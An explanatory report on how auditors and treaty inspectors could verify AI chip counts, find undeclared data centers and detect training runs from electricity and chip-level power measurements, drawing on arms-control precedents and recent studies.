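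Some of the chips may have been in storage. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had said on a podcast that the company could have "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can’t plug in", according to Benzinga. That could explain why Microsoft had installed fewer Blackwells than it seemed to have bought, but not the gap between capacity and chips. If Microsoft had several gigawatts of empty, powered halls ready for AI, it could have plugged the stored chips in there.

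Unfinished buildings would better explain that gap. In April, Microsoft said that its Fairwater site in Wisconsin was coming into operation, but satellite images showed only part of it working, and in May the company acknowledged that the site had not yet opened. eWeek reports that the first Fairwater facility there became fully operational in June. Comparing a chip count from shortly before an opening with capacity from shortly after it would show a shortage of chips even if both figures were correct. Microsoft added about a gigawatt of capacity in the quarter to June alone, so a mismatch of a few months could account for a good part of the lower estimate's gap.

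The internal documents may also have left out some data centers connected with OpenAI. The higher estimate assumes that all 10 gigawatts serve AI, but Microsoft also runs a very large conventional cloud business. A later figure for Microsoft's capacity, 12 gigawatts, includes space leased from companies such as CoreWeave, Nscale and Lambda (ServerNews, *Microsoft намерена получить 38 ГВт мощностей ЦОД к 2032 году*, 2026). Those companies may own the chips in the space they lease out. If so, the power would count toward Microsoft's capacity, but the chips would not appear on its list.

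The Guardian had only company-wide totals, so it could not tell these explanations apart, but an auditor with meter readings and a chip list for each building could. An unfinished hall would have a large grid connection and a very low reading, while a site missing from the documents would have a high reading and no chips listed. Chips in storage would appear in the purchase records but not in any building's electricity use, so the auditor would have to count them at the warehouse.

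## What can inspectors establish on a site visit?

If a law or treaty lets inspectors into the building, they can count the racks and read the labels. A facility meter can't show whether a site has 50,000 undeclared chips or is using its declared ones more heavily. Scher and Thiergart regard site visits as the main way to track AI chips until chips can securely report their own location. Countries would declare their data centers and chips, and inspectors would check whether a random sample of the listed chips was there.

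Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of checking chip identities and counts as "High", meaning that they know of no major technological hurdle. They think it would take less than a year to set up. Their rating assumes that governments would act as forcefully as the United States did after the September 11 attacks, and they have low confidence in most of their ratings. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likewise calls physical inspection "currently deployable", but notes that it takes a lot of labor and can't be continuous.

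### A visit step by step

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) sets out a procedure for checking exported chips that would also suit in-house accelerators. Before the visit, the operator sends its inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks, delivery records and the names of the employees who will escort the inspectors. On site, the inspectors compare the serial numbers of a random sample of chips with the operator's equipment database, photograph what they find and report any discrepancies.

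The operator should submit its list before anyone draws the sample, so that it can't correct the entries that inspectors are about to check. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) describes a way to draw items from a list that its owner has committed to, without relying on one party to choose fairly. In its calculations, an item that the owner can't reveal counts as a failure. Inspectors need a similar rule for racks that the operator refuses to open. Otherwise, the operator could excuse any missing chip by saying that a customer is using it.

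To read the number on the chip itself, a technician usually has to move jobs off the server, shut it down, pull it out and remove the metal cooling plate that covers the chip package. Inspectors would therefore probably rely on the label on the circuit board for most checks and uncover the package for only a few.

Labels are also easy to fake. In a 2026 indictment, American prosecutors accused three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle AI servers to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the scheme involved showing inspectors non-working replicas with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check their escorts' credentials, examine labels for signs of tampering, and confirm that the equipment works.

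### How many chips to check

If inspectors pick chips at random from the list, their chance of finding at least one false entry is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Here f is the share of the list that is false and n is the number of chips checked. *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, used this formula to calculate that 229 checks would give a 90% chance of noticing that 10,000 chips out of a million were missing. Raising the chance to 95% takes 299 checks. The table shows how quickly the number of checks grows as f falls.

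| False share of the list | False entries among a million | Checks for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 100 | about 30,000 |
| 0.0016% | 16 | about 171,000 |

The last row matches the lowest limit in the treaty proposals, 16 chips. Its sample is such a large part of the fleet that the simple formula, which allows inspectors to pick the same chip twice, overstates the work. The exact formula is:

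chance of detection = 1 − C(N − D, n) ÷ C(N, n)

N is the number of entries on the list, D is the number of false ones, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

When inspectors check only a small sample, the size of the fleet hardly matters. If 1% of the entries are false, each check has a 1% chance of finding one, whatever the length of the list. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, inspectors would need 294 checks on a list of 10,000 chips and 299 on a list of a million. But 1% of a larger fleet is more chips, so if the limit on false entries is a fixed number of chips, inspectors would need more checks at a larger company.

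False entries are unlikely to be scattered evenly, because an operator that diverted 1% of its chips would probably take whole racks. If inspectors then checked every chip in five racks of 64, they would examine 320 chips but have only about a 5% chance of picking a false rack. Checking one chip in each of 299 racks would raise that chance to 95%. Inspectors should therefore spread their sample over many racks, although this means more walking and more servers to shut down.

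Inspectors will also find honest mistakes in the chip list. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) estimates that data centers have to replace 0.5% of their chips because of manufacturing defects that factory tests missed. In a fleet of a million, that would be 5,000 chips over the fleet's lifetime. If recent repairs had left 0.1% of the list out of date, a sample of 299 would have a 26% chance of including at least one wrong entry. Inspectors would have to ask for the repair record and the removed chip before treating a mismatch as a sign of cheating.

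A false entry on the list is more serious if supplier invoices show how many chips the company received, because the missing chip must then be somewhere else. Even if inspectors find every chip they sample from the list, they have only tested whether the listed chips exist.

### From the floor back to the list

To look for unlisted chips, inspectors can reverse the procedure by picking random positions in the hall, reading the labels there and checking whether each number is on the list. If 1,000 of the 100,000 accelerators in a hall are unlisted, 299 checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

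Inspectors would find most extra racks by counting them. Checking a sample of installed chips against the list is more useful for finding changes inside the declared racks, such as newer chips in place of the listed ones. Electricity readings might not reveal such a swap, but the new chips' serial numbers would not match the list.

These checks cover only the rooms that inspectors enter. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest borrowing a practice from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors compare nuclear plants with their design documents, partly through visits during construction. A similar comparison at a data center could rule out hidden rooms. Inspectors could also follow the power cables and coolant pipes from where they enter the building to where they end. Under some agreements, IAEA inspectors already on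 a site can ask to see another part of it with two hours' notice.

Tracing cables works much better for finding large hidden halls than small ones. At Google's figure of nearly 1.1 kilowatts per chip, 20,000 undeclared Ironwood chips would need about 22 megawatts, which requires heavy electrical equipment. Sixteen chips would need about 17 kilowatts, less than two racks of ordinary servers use. Baker and colleagues consider these design checks a supplement to stronger methods.

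### Recognizing a chip that only its operator knows

A hyperscaler could present one of its own accelerators as a networking chip, or an old model as a new one, and an inspector might not notice. An auditor can buy an Nvidia chip to learn what it looks like, but very few people outside Microsoft and its suppliers have handled Microsoft's Maia AI chip.

The auditor needs reference samples of the chips, preferably sent directly by the packager or design partner so that the operator cannot substitute something else. Inspectors can compare a package's size and markings with those of the sample, and X-ray the package to see what is inside without destroying it. Google's Ironwood, for example, should contain two processor dies with stacks of memory beside them. For a new model, the auditor could also cut open a few units and compare the dies with the foundry's records.

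Inspectors can check a whole chip model effectively by destroying a few units, but this is a poor way to find a small number of disguised chips. *TPAD* (2015), a paper on malicious changes to chips, considers a batch of 100,000 in which 50 have been altered. An inspector would have to destroy more than 8,000 chips to have a 99% chance of finding at least one of the 50.

An X-ray also can't show whether a chip works. An operator could move working chips elsewhere and replace them with packaging rejects, many of which would look perfect. To rule this out, inspectors need to see the servers running and drawing a normal amount of power.

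Avellar and Grunewald also propose random return requests, in which the auditor names a few serial numbers and the owner must ship those chips to an inspection office, for example within 24 to 48 hours. This would give the auditor time to X-ray a chip properly, and the owner could use a spare in the meantime. Meeting the deadline is meant to show that an exported chip is still in the country it was exported to. It wouldn't show which American data center a chip came from, since a hidden site could ship it just as quickly.

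Even a genuine chip can carry a false serial number. Scher and Thiergart warn that basic serial numbers are "not adversarially robust", meaning they don't hold up against someone determined to cheat. If an operator copied one number onto two chips, inspectors would notice only if they examined both. Inspectors could make such copying harder by attaching their own tamper-evident tags on the first visit.

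### Seals and cameras between visits

Once inspectors have checked a rack, they can put a tamper-evident seal on its door. If the seal is intact at the next visit, they don't have to check the chips inside again.

Repairs limit how long the seals last. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at an American supercomputing center, where staff replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, a fleet of a million chips would need 4,500 replacements a year. With 64 chips to a rack, technicians would break the seals on about a quarter of the 15,625 racks each year. CNAS had estimated a failure rate of about 5% from Nvidia's specifications and the record of an older supercomputer. At that rate, technicians would open nearly every rack each year. Nobody has published comparable figures for TPUs or Trainium.

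Cameras can record who opens a rack and what they take out. Scher and Thiergart expect inspectors to install their own cameras and point them at the chips. Baker and colleagues would make the cameras tamper-evident and have inspectors check them on site. Avellar and Grunewald recommend placing each camera in view of another, so that anyone who interferes with one appears on the other's recording. Because AI can now generate convincing fake video, they also suggest adding laser scanners that detect movement around the racks, so that an operator would have to fake two kinds of data at once.

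Scher and Thiergart also describe monitoring every entrance so that inspectors can see what goes in and out. They rate this "High" too, and say it could take up to two years to set up. Inspectors could also leave equipment behind to measure what the chips are doing, but this is a separate and harder task.

### Chips that move ahead of the inspectors

An operator with too few chips at one site could bring in some from another before a visit. The IAEA calls this "borrowing" and has two main ways to prevent it.

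Inspectors can visit several sites at the same time, so that the same item can't appear at more than one of them. This works only if they pick the right sites. If a company has 20 data centers and inspectors visit two at random, the chance that they choose one particular pair is 1 in 190. They would do better to watch the loading docks at all 20 sites, stop movements between them for a few days, and visit the sites in turn.

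Inspectors can also arrive at short notice on a random date. At some nuclear fuel plants, the operator regularly submits data about its operations to an electronic mailbox, before it knows whether inspectors are coming. Inspectors then check the plant against what the operator has already declared. A hyperscaler could similarly submit its rack list every night.

Inspecting at short notice makes it hard to hide large numbers of chips. Ten thousand Ironwood chips fill about 157 racks, which staff would have to drain, disconnect, load onto trucks and install again. They might manage that with a week's warning, but not overnight. Short notice is less effective against the removal of a few dozen chips, which would fit in a van.

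### What past inspections suggest

In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (2026), Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari looked for lessons in a database of arms control agreements kept by the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University. The study covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two countries, the parties inspected each other in 95% of cases. Treaties with more members used inspectors from an international institution in 47% of cases, about ten times as often as two-party treaties did.

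These institutional inspectors used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as countries that inspected each other. Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that an AI treaty should rely mainly on continuous monitoring and use site visits to investigate anything unusual. They also propose that unusual readings automatically trigger an inspection, because countries have tended not to demand one when the suspected country had a powerful ally.

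The figures show how treaties organized inspections, not how often inspectors caught cheating. The difference in remote monitoring may also come from what the institutions inspect. Stored nuclear material can stay under the same seal for years, but data center technicians have to keep opening racks.

The same difference weakens the study's best example of watching an entrance. Under a 1987 treaty, 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for 13 years and watched every truck that left. Moving a missile takes a truck, whereas one person can carry several accelerators in a box. Guards at a data center's loading dock would notice 157 racks leaving, but they would have to search everyone who walked out to stop small thefts.

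Inspectors have also missed large programs by concentrating on what a country declared. Avellar and Grunewald partly blame the IAEA's focus on individual facilities for its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The agency later began assessing all the information it had about a country's nuclear activities.

### What inspectors don't need to see

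Operators have reason to worry about letting visitors see how they connect and cool their chips and which customers use them. Harack and colleagues call the general problem the transparency-security tradeoff, because the openness that proves compliance may also make a country less secure.

Nuclear inspectors have worked with similar restrictions for decades. The IAEA's agreements allow "managed access", which lets a country protect commercial or security secrets as long as inspectors can still do their job. At uranium enrichment plants, inspectors can enter the centrifuge halls at short notice, but the agreed rules limit how often they go in and what they do there. They can look around, take measurements and samples, and check seals.

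In a data hall, the operator could cover screens and network cabling, keep inspectors to an agreed route and supply a camera that takes close-up pictures of labels, but the inspectors would still choose which racks to inspect. X-rays and teardowns reveal much more about a chip's design, so a neutral laboratory could do them and report only whether the chip matched the reference sample. Baker and colleagues think that companies and countries would more easily trust inspectors from a third party than from a rival, although a third party may take longer to set up and would lack access to a major state's intelligence.

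### How many inspectors it would take

CNAS estimated that staff would need less than 10 minutes to examine a chip that an owner had mailed in. Inspectors on site also have to walk between racks and wait for technicians, so 20 minutes per chip is a more cautious assumption. If they work in pairs for eight hours a day, 299 checks would take about 25 person-days and 2,995 would take about 250.

Suppose inspectors repeat the checks every three months and each spends 100 days a year inside data centers. For a fleet of a million chips, two inspectors could easily do 299 checks per round, while 2,995 checks would take 10 inspectors and 30,000 would take about 100. Finding 16 missing chips would take about 570 inspectors for a single company, compared with the roughly 100 that the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has for the whole world.

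The middle option of 2,995 checks per round looks realistic. If the company had 20 sites, it would take about 50 person-days per site each year, which is the most that the IAEA's standard agreement allows for routine inspections of a nuclear reactor.

*Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, by Aarne and Grunewald, gives a much lower cost estimate, but for inspections meant to detect diverted chips. It proposes about 70 inspections a month for every million exported chips, at a cost of $2.5 million a year, which would give a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a random chip within six months. In a typical inspection, the auditor would compare the number of servers at a site with the records and examine only a few closely. That is about $3,000 per inspection, which might pay for a visit to a small data center but not for several days at a large campus. For comparison, American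 export officials currently make about 1,500 checks a year for all controlled goods.

Inspectors who count chips, read labels and trace cables need the skills of a data center technician, not an AI researcher, so hiring them may be easier than Andersson Sundén and colleagues fear. They note that international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior machine learning engineers may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

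## Could chips be kept at sites nobody has declared?

Inspectors can visit only the buildings they know about, so an operator could hide chips at an undeclared site while its declared sites pass every inspection. To rule this out, an auditor has to apply the completeness test to whole buildings and show that no data center is missing from the company's list.

### Known owners, unknown addresses

Outsiders know much more about who owns AI chips than about where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of them to an owner, but the sites it had located held only about 15% of the 20.2 million.

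The 15% was originally a share of computing power, not of chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* reported that 13 large American sites held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered by late 2025. The figure is also out of date, since Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing power on December 3, 2026, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%.

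Most of the rest is probably not secret. Epoch AI gives priority to large sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. Its researchers also depend on leads, which a company with a secret site would try not to leave. They usually learn about a site from a company announcement, a news report or another database before looking for it in satellite images. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county and recognized buildings like the ones Amazon has in Indiana.

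Five companies (Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle) own over 70% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. If that share still holds, about a third of their computing power is at sites missing from the database, even if they own all the computing power at the sites it lists.

Koopmanschap and Barten also use ownership to estimate a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. They expect that researchers could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million chips too, which would leave about a million without a known owner. But this limit doesn't apply to a hyperscaler that hides its own chips, because people can know that Google owns a TPU without knowing which building it is in.

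Public lists can miss many of a company's data centers. SourceMaterial's *Amazon's hidden data centres* (2025) reports that Amazon had 924 data centers in 2023, according to internal records, while industry estimates ranged from 100 to 475. One online directory listed four Amazon sites in Germany, but the records listed 50.

Much of the difference probably comes from rented space. In early 2024, Amazon used more than 440 colocation data centers, buildings where several companies typically rent space, according to the Daily Herald's *Amazon data center tally tops 900 amid AI frenzy, documents show*. These sites provided about a fifth of its computing power. SourceMaterial reports that they used over 7.8 million megawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, which works out to an average of about 2 MW per site.

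Amazon keeps the addresses private for security and competitive reasons, and many of these buildings may contain no AI accelerators. Researchers who track data centers told reporters they couldn't find every site because the rental agreements are private. An auditor with access to Amazon's accounts would have a much easier job, because the accounts would show its payments to landlords. The records show at least 180 partners, so the auditor could ask each one for the addresses and power use of the space Amazon rents.

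### How small a site can be before satellites miss it

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites reliably detect data centers above about 10 MW, which they equate to 10,000 H100s. Below that size, a data center's cooling equipment starts to look like that of an ordinary building.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling equipment | Where else it is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Much larger buildings |
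| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small air-conditioning units | 43% of American commercial buildings |

Cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. A site with 10,000 H100s needs about 2,000 square meters of floor space. Among American commercial buildings, 43% of those above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is suspicious. A data center with 100 H100s fits in a 12-meter container.

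Electricity records also become less useful as sites get smaller. A utility would notice a constant 10 MW load, although smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Millions of American businesses could plausibly use 0.1 MW around the clock.

The direct evidence for the 10 MW limit comes from a data center classifier that Joshua Clymer released in 2025. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed every one below. The sample included only four smaller sites, with capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. A classifier that finds half of all small data centers would still miss all four about 6% of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their limit is based on a single analysis,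 and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

If a classifier wrongly flagged one ordinary building in a thousand, a search of a million buildings would also give investigators about 1,000 innocent sites to check.

In-house accelerators that draw 10 MW can have much more computing power than 10,000 H100s. A full Ironwood superpod, for example, uses nearly 10 MW but has the computing power of about 21,000 H100s. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside, so analysts have to recognize them by their shape instead.

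All these limits assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult to hide 100,000 H100s, but they can't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000.

Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, examined whether a government could train a large model on the seabed with 100,000 H100s. Power and cooling would be manageable, and satellites would probably not detect the heat. Repairs would be the main obstacle. When Meta trained a Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, 100,000 H100s would have one about every half hour.

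Construction would also attract attention, because only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the power cables such a site would need. Teague and colleagues conclude that a government could more easily hide a data center underground or in an ordinary industrial building.

### Tracking chips instead of buildings

Scher and Thiergart prefer to track chips from the factory because they doubt that anyone can reliably find small data centers. They imagine a government that wants to use 100,000 H100s for a forbidden training run and spreads them over 20 sites. Each site would have 5,000 chips and need about 6 MW, as much power as 5,500 American homes use. That is too little to stand out and is below the satellite limit. Even if splitting up the run made it 30% more expensive, a determined government could afford it.

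The example assumes that developers can train one model across distant sites. Google has trained Gemini models in multiple data centers, though with very fast links between them. Newer methods send much less data between sites. In *Import AI 398*, Clark (2025) described work at Google DeepMind that reduced the required bandwidth by a factor of 100. Clark warned that distributed training undermines policies based on monitoring large data centers.

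Scher and Thiergart give two other reasons to track chips. More than 80% of data center electricity in 2024 went to work other than AI, so a register of all data centers would include many buildings with no AI chips, including some that run secret government networks. The second reason is that the chips come from fewer than 20 factories.

Auditors might concentrate on large sites because those contain far more computing power. According to Epoch AI, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis has the computing power of about 1.1 million H100s, 11 times as much as all 20 hidden sites in the example. A secret project using those 20 sites could not keep up with the largest declared projects. Scher and Thiergart accept that auditors might need to watch only the companies with the most computing power if a rule concerns only the most capable models of the day. They also think monitoring data centers may be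 enough for domestic regulation, where companies are less likely to go to such lengths to cheat.

Whether small undeclared sites could break a fixed limit on training depends on how low the limit is. Running 8-bit operations at half their peak speed, the 5,000 H100s at a single 6 MW site would perform 10²⁴ operations, the maximum in the Scher draft treaty, in about 56 hours. One site could therefore break the treaty without any distributed training. *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* set their maximum at 10²⁷, which would take one such site more than six years, so under that limit small sites are a serious threat only if an operator can combine them. All 20 sites working together would need about four months, or five if splitting up the run made it 30% slower.

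Tracking chips would also shorten the search for hidden sites. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if every new chip goes to a monitored site, auditors only have to look for hidden sites when an agreement begins, because no new chips can reach those sites later.

### A secret site or a declared one?

Suppose a hyperscaler has 20,000 Ironwoods that it doesn't want to declare. They would need about 22 MW, more than twice the satellite limit. A separate building for them would need a power supply, cooling equipment, staff and usually permits, and any of these could reveal it. At a declared gigawatt site, the same chips would add only about 2% to electricity use, well within the margin of error of power accounting. The cooling equipment and technicians would already be there.

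If the auditor relies on electricity readings and satellite images, chips are therefore easier to hide at the declared site. Site visits make an undeclared site the better hiding place, because inspectors counting racks would find about 313 too many at the declared site but would have no reason to visit a building they didn't know about.

Rented space is harder to check than either. The building is publicly known, and its cooling equipment and electricity use look normal because other tenants use them too. An outsider can't tell which tenant has AI accelerators. But the landlord is a separate company that keeps its own contracts and often meters each tenant's power, so a hyperscaler would need the landlord's help to hide the space from an auditor who asked.

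A company acting alone would also have to hide the rent and electricity payments from its own finance staff, but a government could supply the building and power itself.

A complete production balance would show that 20,000 chips were missing, no matter where the operator had put them, so the auditor would know how many to look for.

### Chips made before the records began

The production balance can't reveal missing chips if nobody recorded how many existed at the start. Epoch AI's ownership data start in 2022, when Google had already been making TPUs for years.

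For these chips, the auditor has to start from the operator's declaration, which gives the operator a chance to cheat. If the operator leaves out 50,000 old chips, later checks against the declaration won't reveal them. An auditor could look for old invoices from the design partner and assembly records from the server makers. But if these show more chips than the operator declared, the operator can claim it scrapped the rest before anyone required certificates.

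Chips become less useful for secret work as they age. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing power chips deliver per watt rises by a factor of 1.6 each year. At that rate, five-year-old chips need about ten times as much electricity as new ones for the same work, so a site full of them would be larger and easier to find. But even if 5% of the chips failed each year, more than three-quarters would still work after five years, and better algorithms would let them train more capable models than before.

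Because the stock of unrecorded chips keeps growing, Scher and Thiergart want governments to act before any treaty exists. They suggest requiring large cloud companies to report where their AI data centers are, with a lower threshold than in President Biden's executive order. They also suggest tax incentives for universities and startups that move small numbers of chips into large data centers.

### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

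A secret data center needs people to build and run it, and any of them might reveal it. Baker and colleagues describe whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence as three largely independent ways of verifying an agreement. All three have precedents and could start without new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work.

The chance that someone reports a site depends on how many people know about it and how loyal they are. If each person had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be about 39% with 50 people and about 95% with 300. An operator would choose the most loyal people, so the real chances are probably lower. Small sites need fewer staff, so they are harder to discover through informants as well as by satellite.

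Employees also have to realize that something is wrong. A technician at one of Amazon's 900 data centers would see racks of accelerators but might not know whether the company had declared them. An auditor could show staff at each site what the company had reported about their building.

The leaked Amazon records gave a far more accurate count than the commercial directories, but journalists published the 2023 figures only in November 2025. In 2024, a former employee wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, warning that undisclosed data centers could conceal a cloud computing monopoly. According to SourceMaterial, the commission did not open a monopoly investigation.

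An auditor could interview construction managers, network engineers and finance staff separately about which sites they work with, then compare their answers with the declared list. This doesn't depend on an employee deciding to come forward. Interviews should work well against honest mistakes, such as a forgotten rented hall. Baker and colleagues note that their success against deliberate concealment depends on whether the people involved can lie without getting caught. Better lie detectors might help, but governments could abuse them.

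Both methods are likely to work better on companies than on governments. Scher and Thiergart expect companies to be more law-abiding and more likely to have whistleblowers. A government running a secret project can threaten its staff with prison.

Intelligence agencies can recruit informants and intercept communications without the other country's permission, but their technical methods have limits. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the distinctive network traffic of a training run stays inside the data center. Sensors that pick up vibrations from cooling equipment have to be close to the building, so agencies can use them to help confirm a suspicion but not to search a whole country.

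Other parties to a treaty may also distrust intelligence they can't check, and the agency that gathered it may refuse to reveal its source. Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include challenge inspections, which let inspectors visit a suspected site. The agency could then give inspectors an address, and they could check whether the building contained AI chips.

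## Can an auditor tell what the chips are used for?

Inspectors who find every chip still don't know what the chips compute. The same accelerator can train a model in the morning and answer users' requests in the afternoon without anyone moving or rewiring it.

The way chips are used can also change much faster than the number of chips. A cluster of 10,000 H100s could reach the Scher draft treaty's limit on training in about 28 hours, so an auditor who visits every three months would probably miss the run. The auditor needs evidence that covers nearly all the time between visits.

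How much evidence an auditor needs depends on the rule. If a site may only run finished models, the auditor has to tell training from inference. If the rule limits the size of training runs, the auditor also has to estimate how much computation took place. If a company has to test each new model before releasing it, the auditor needs to know which model the chips trained.

### Job logs, accounts and bills

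A cloud company's scheduling software assigns jobs to chips and logs each program that ran, when it ran, how many chips it used and which employee's or customer's account it ran from. The auditor can add up the hours. A site with 100,000 chips has 2.4 million chip-hours available each day, so if the log accounts for 2 million, the company has to explain the other 400,000 as idle time or repairs. But the company writes the software and keeps the log, so the auditor has to look for evidence that could contradict the log.

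Customer bills are the best such evidence for rented chips. Anthropic, for example, has its own records of the TPUs it leases, and the auditor could compare them with Google's. The bills show how many chips a customer used and for how long, but usually not what it computed. When Google's own AI lab uses the chips, any bill is internal, so the auditor has no outside customer's records to check it against.

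Staff accounts can show whether a company's description of a site is plausible. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors listed in the paper on OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 in the one on Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 in the one on Google's Gemini. If hundreds of researchers regularly start computing jobs at a site that supposedly only serves users, the auditor should ask why. This check will weaken if AI takes over more of the researchers' work. Baker and colleagues also suggest asking whether the declared work makes business sense. They would be suspicious of an AI company that claimed to have spent $1 billion worth of computing on weather simulations.

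Once the auditor has a reliable chip count, electricity readings can also contradict a log. Idle chips draw little power, so a hall whose chips are all logged as idle shouldn't be using 80% of its normal power.

### The rhythm of a training run

Training also changes the pattern of a site's electricity use. Developers usually train large models synchronously, so thousands of chips work through each step together. The chips first calculate how the model should change, which takes a lot of power. They then exchange their results, which takes less, and start the next step with the updated model. Because the chips are synchronized, the whole site's power use rises and falls roughly once a second.

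Inference has no such shared rhythm, because servers constantly start new requests and finish old ones. It also tends to leave more power unused. Vercellino and colleagues cite measurements from cloud data centers in which training peaks came within about 3% of the available power, while inference left about 21% spare.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, October 2026) examined whether a facility meter could detect the training rhythm. The main difficulty is that the rhythm drifts. Every step waits for the slowest chip, so an overheated processor or a congested network link can slow the whole run for seconds to hours. A test for one fixed frequency caught 98% of runs with a steady rhythm but only 23% when the rhythm typically drifted by 0.4 cycles per second.

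Kimpson and colleagues therefore used a method from sonar that follows a changing frequency. It cuts a five-minute recording into overlapping 16-second pieces and measures how strongly each frequency stands out in each piece. It then searches for the path through the pieces with the highest score:

score = (total strength along the path − total penalty for changes in frequency) ÷ number of pieces

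A training run scores well because its power use keeps a strong rhythm that changes gradually. Inference uses power irregularly, so its strongest frequency jumps around and it scores poorly.

When the operator did not try to hide training, the method detected at least 96% of runs from a five-minute recording, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%, so a monthly electricity bill would be useless for this purpose.

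A false-alarm rate of 1% is still too high for continuous monitoring. A day has 288 five-minute periods, so a site with no training would set off about three alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the evidence from successive periods and lowered the target false-alarm rate to 0.1% per run.

Against the strongest concealment strategy tried, this combined test caught 44% of the concealed runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. Most of the remaining 13% would have escaped however long the monitoring continued. But in a small training experiment, training with concealment took 93% more computation to reach the same result.

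These times matter most when a treaty's limit is low. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in less than three hours. Even if concealment nearly doubled that time, the run would end within six hours, and the test would miss at least a quarter of such runs. A run of 10²⁷ operations, the maximum in *A Narrow Path*, would take the same cluster about four months, which gives the auditor far more time.

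All these detection rates come from simulated power traces. The simulated training follows published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues had to design the inference load and haven't checked it against real recordings. Facility data are mostly proprietary. Measurements on one chip can't replace them, because a single chip has no others to exchange results with. On one Nvidia A100, the rhythm changed the power draw by only about 0.4%.

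The method also detects regular schedules, which loads other than training can have. Kimpson and colleagues built more elaborate classifiers, and all of them misclassified five other loads as training in at least 97% of recordings. These loads included a stream of user requests arriving at regular intervals and the cycling of a chip's own power controller. An alarm is therefore a reason to investigate but doesn't prove a violation.

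A bigger problem is that hyperscalers may legally train models at many of their sites. The rhythm in power use could reveal training at a site declared for inference only. At a mixed site, the auditor would have to work out which training run caused the rhythm and whether that run was too large. Equipment that smooths a site's power use to protect the grid could also remove the rhythm from the main meter's readings, so the auditor might need meters closer to the chips.

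### Sensors on individual chips

Measurements taken next to the chip contain much more detail. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and took 10 million readings a second. They recorded 17 AI models during training and inference, along with 25 other workloads. From five seconds of data, their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it hadn't been trained on.

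The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power when the chip updated the model. An improved classifier still detected training at least 99% of the time against three of four concealment strategies. Against the fourth, it detected training 48 to 88% of the time, depending on the model, and at least 98% of the time after Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule for detecting the dip. The strategies slowed training by 28 to 69%.

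The 97% is accuracy across three types of work on a real chip, while the 96% for the facility meter is a detection rate in a simulation, so the two are not directly comparable. The practical difference is the number of sensors. A fleet of a million chips would need a million probes, while one facility meter can cover a building. Baker and colleagues suggest that one sensor per rack might be enough if the auditor can accept larger errors. At 64 chips per rack, that would still be more than 15,000 sensors.

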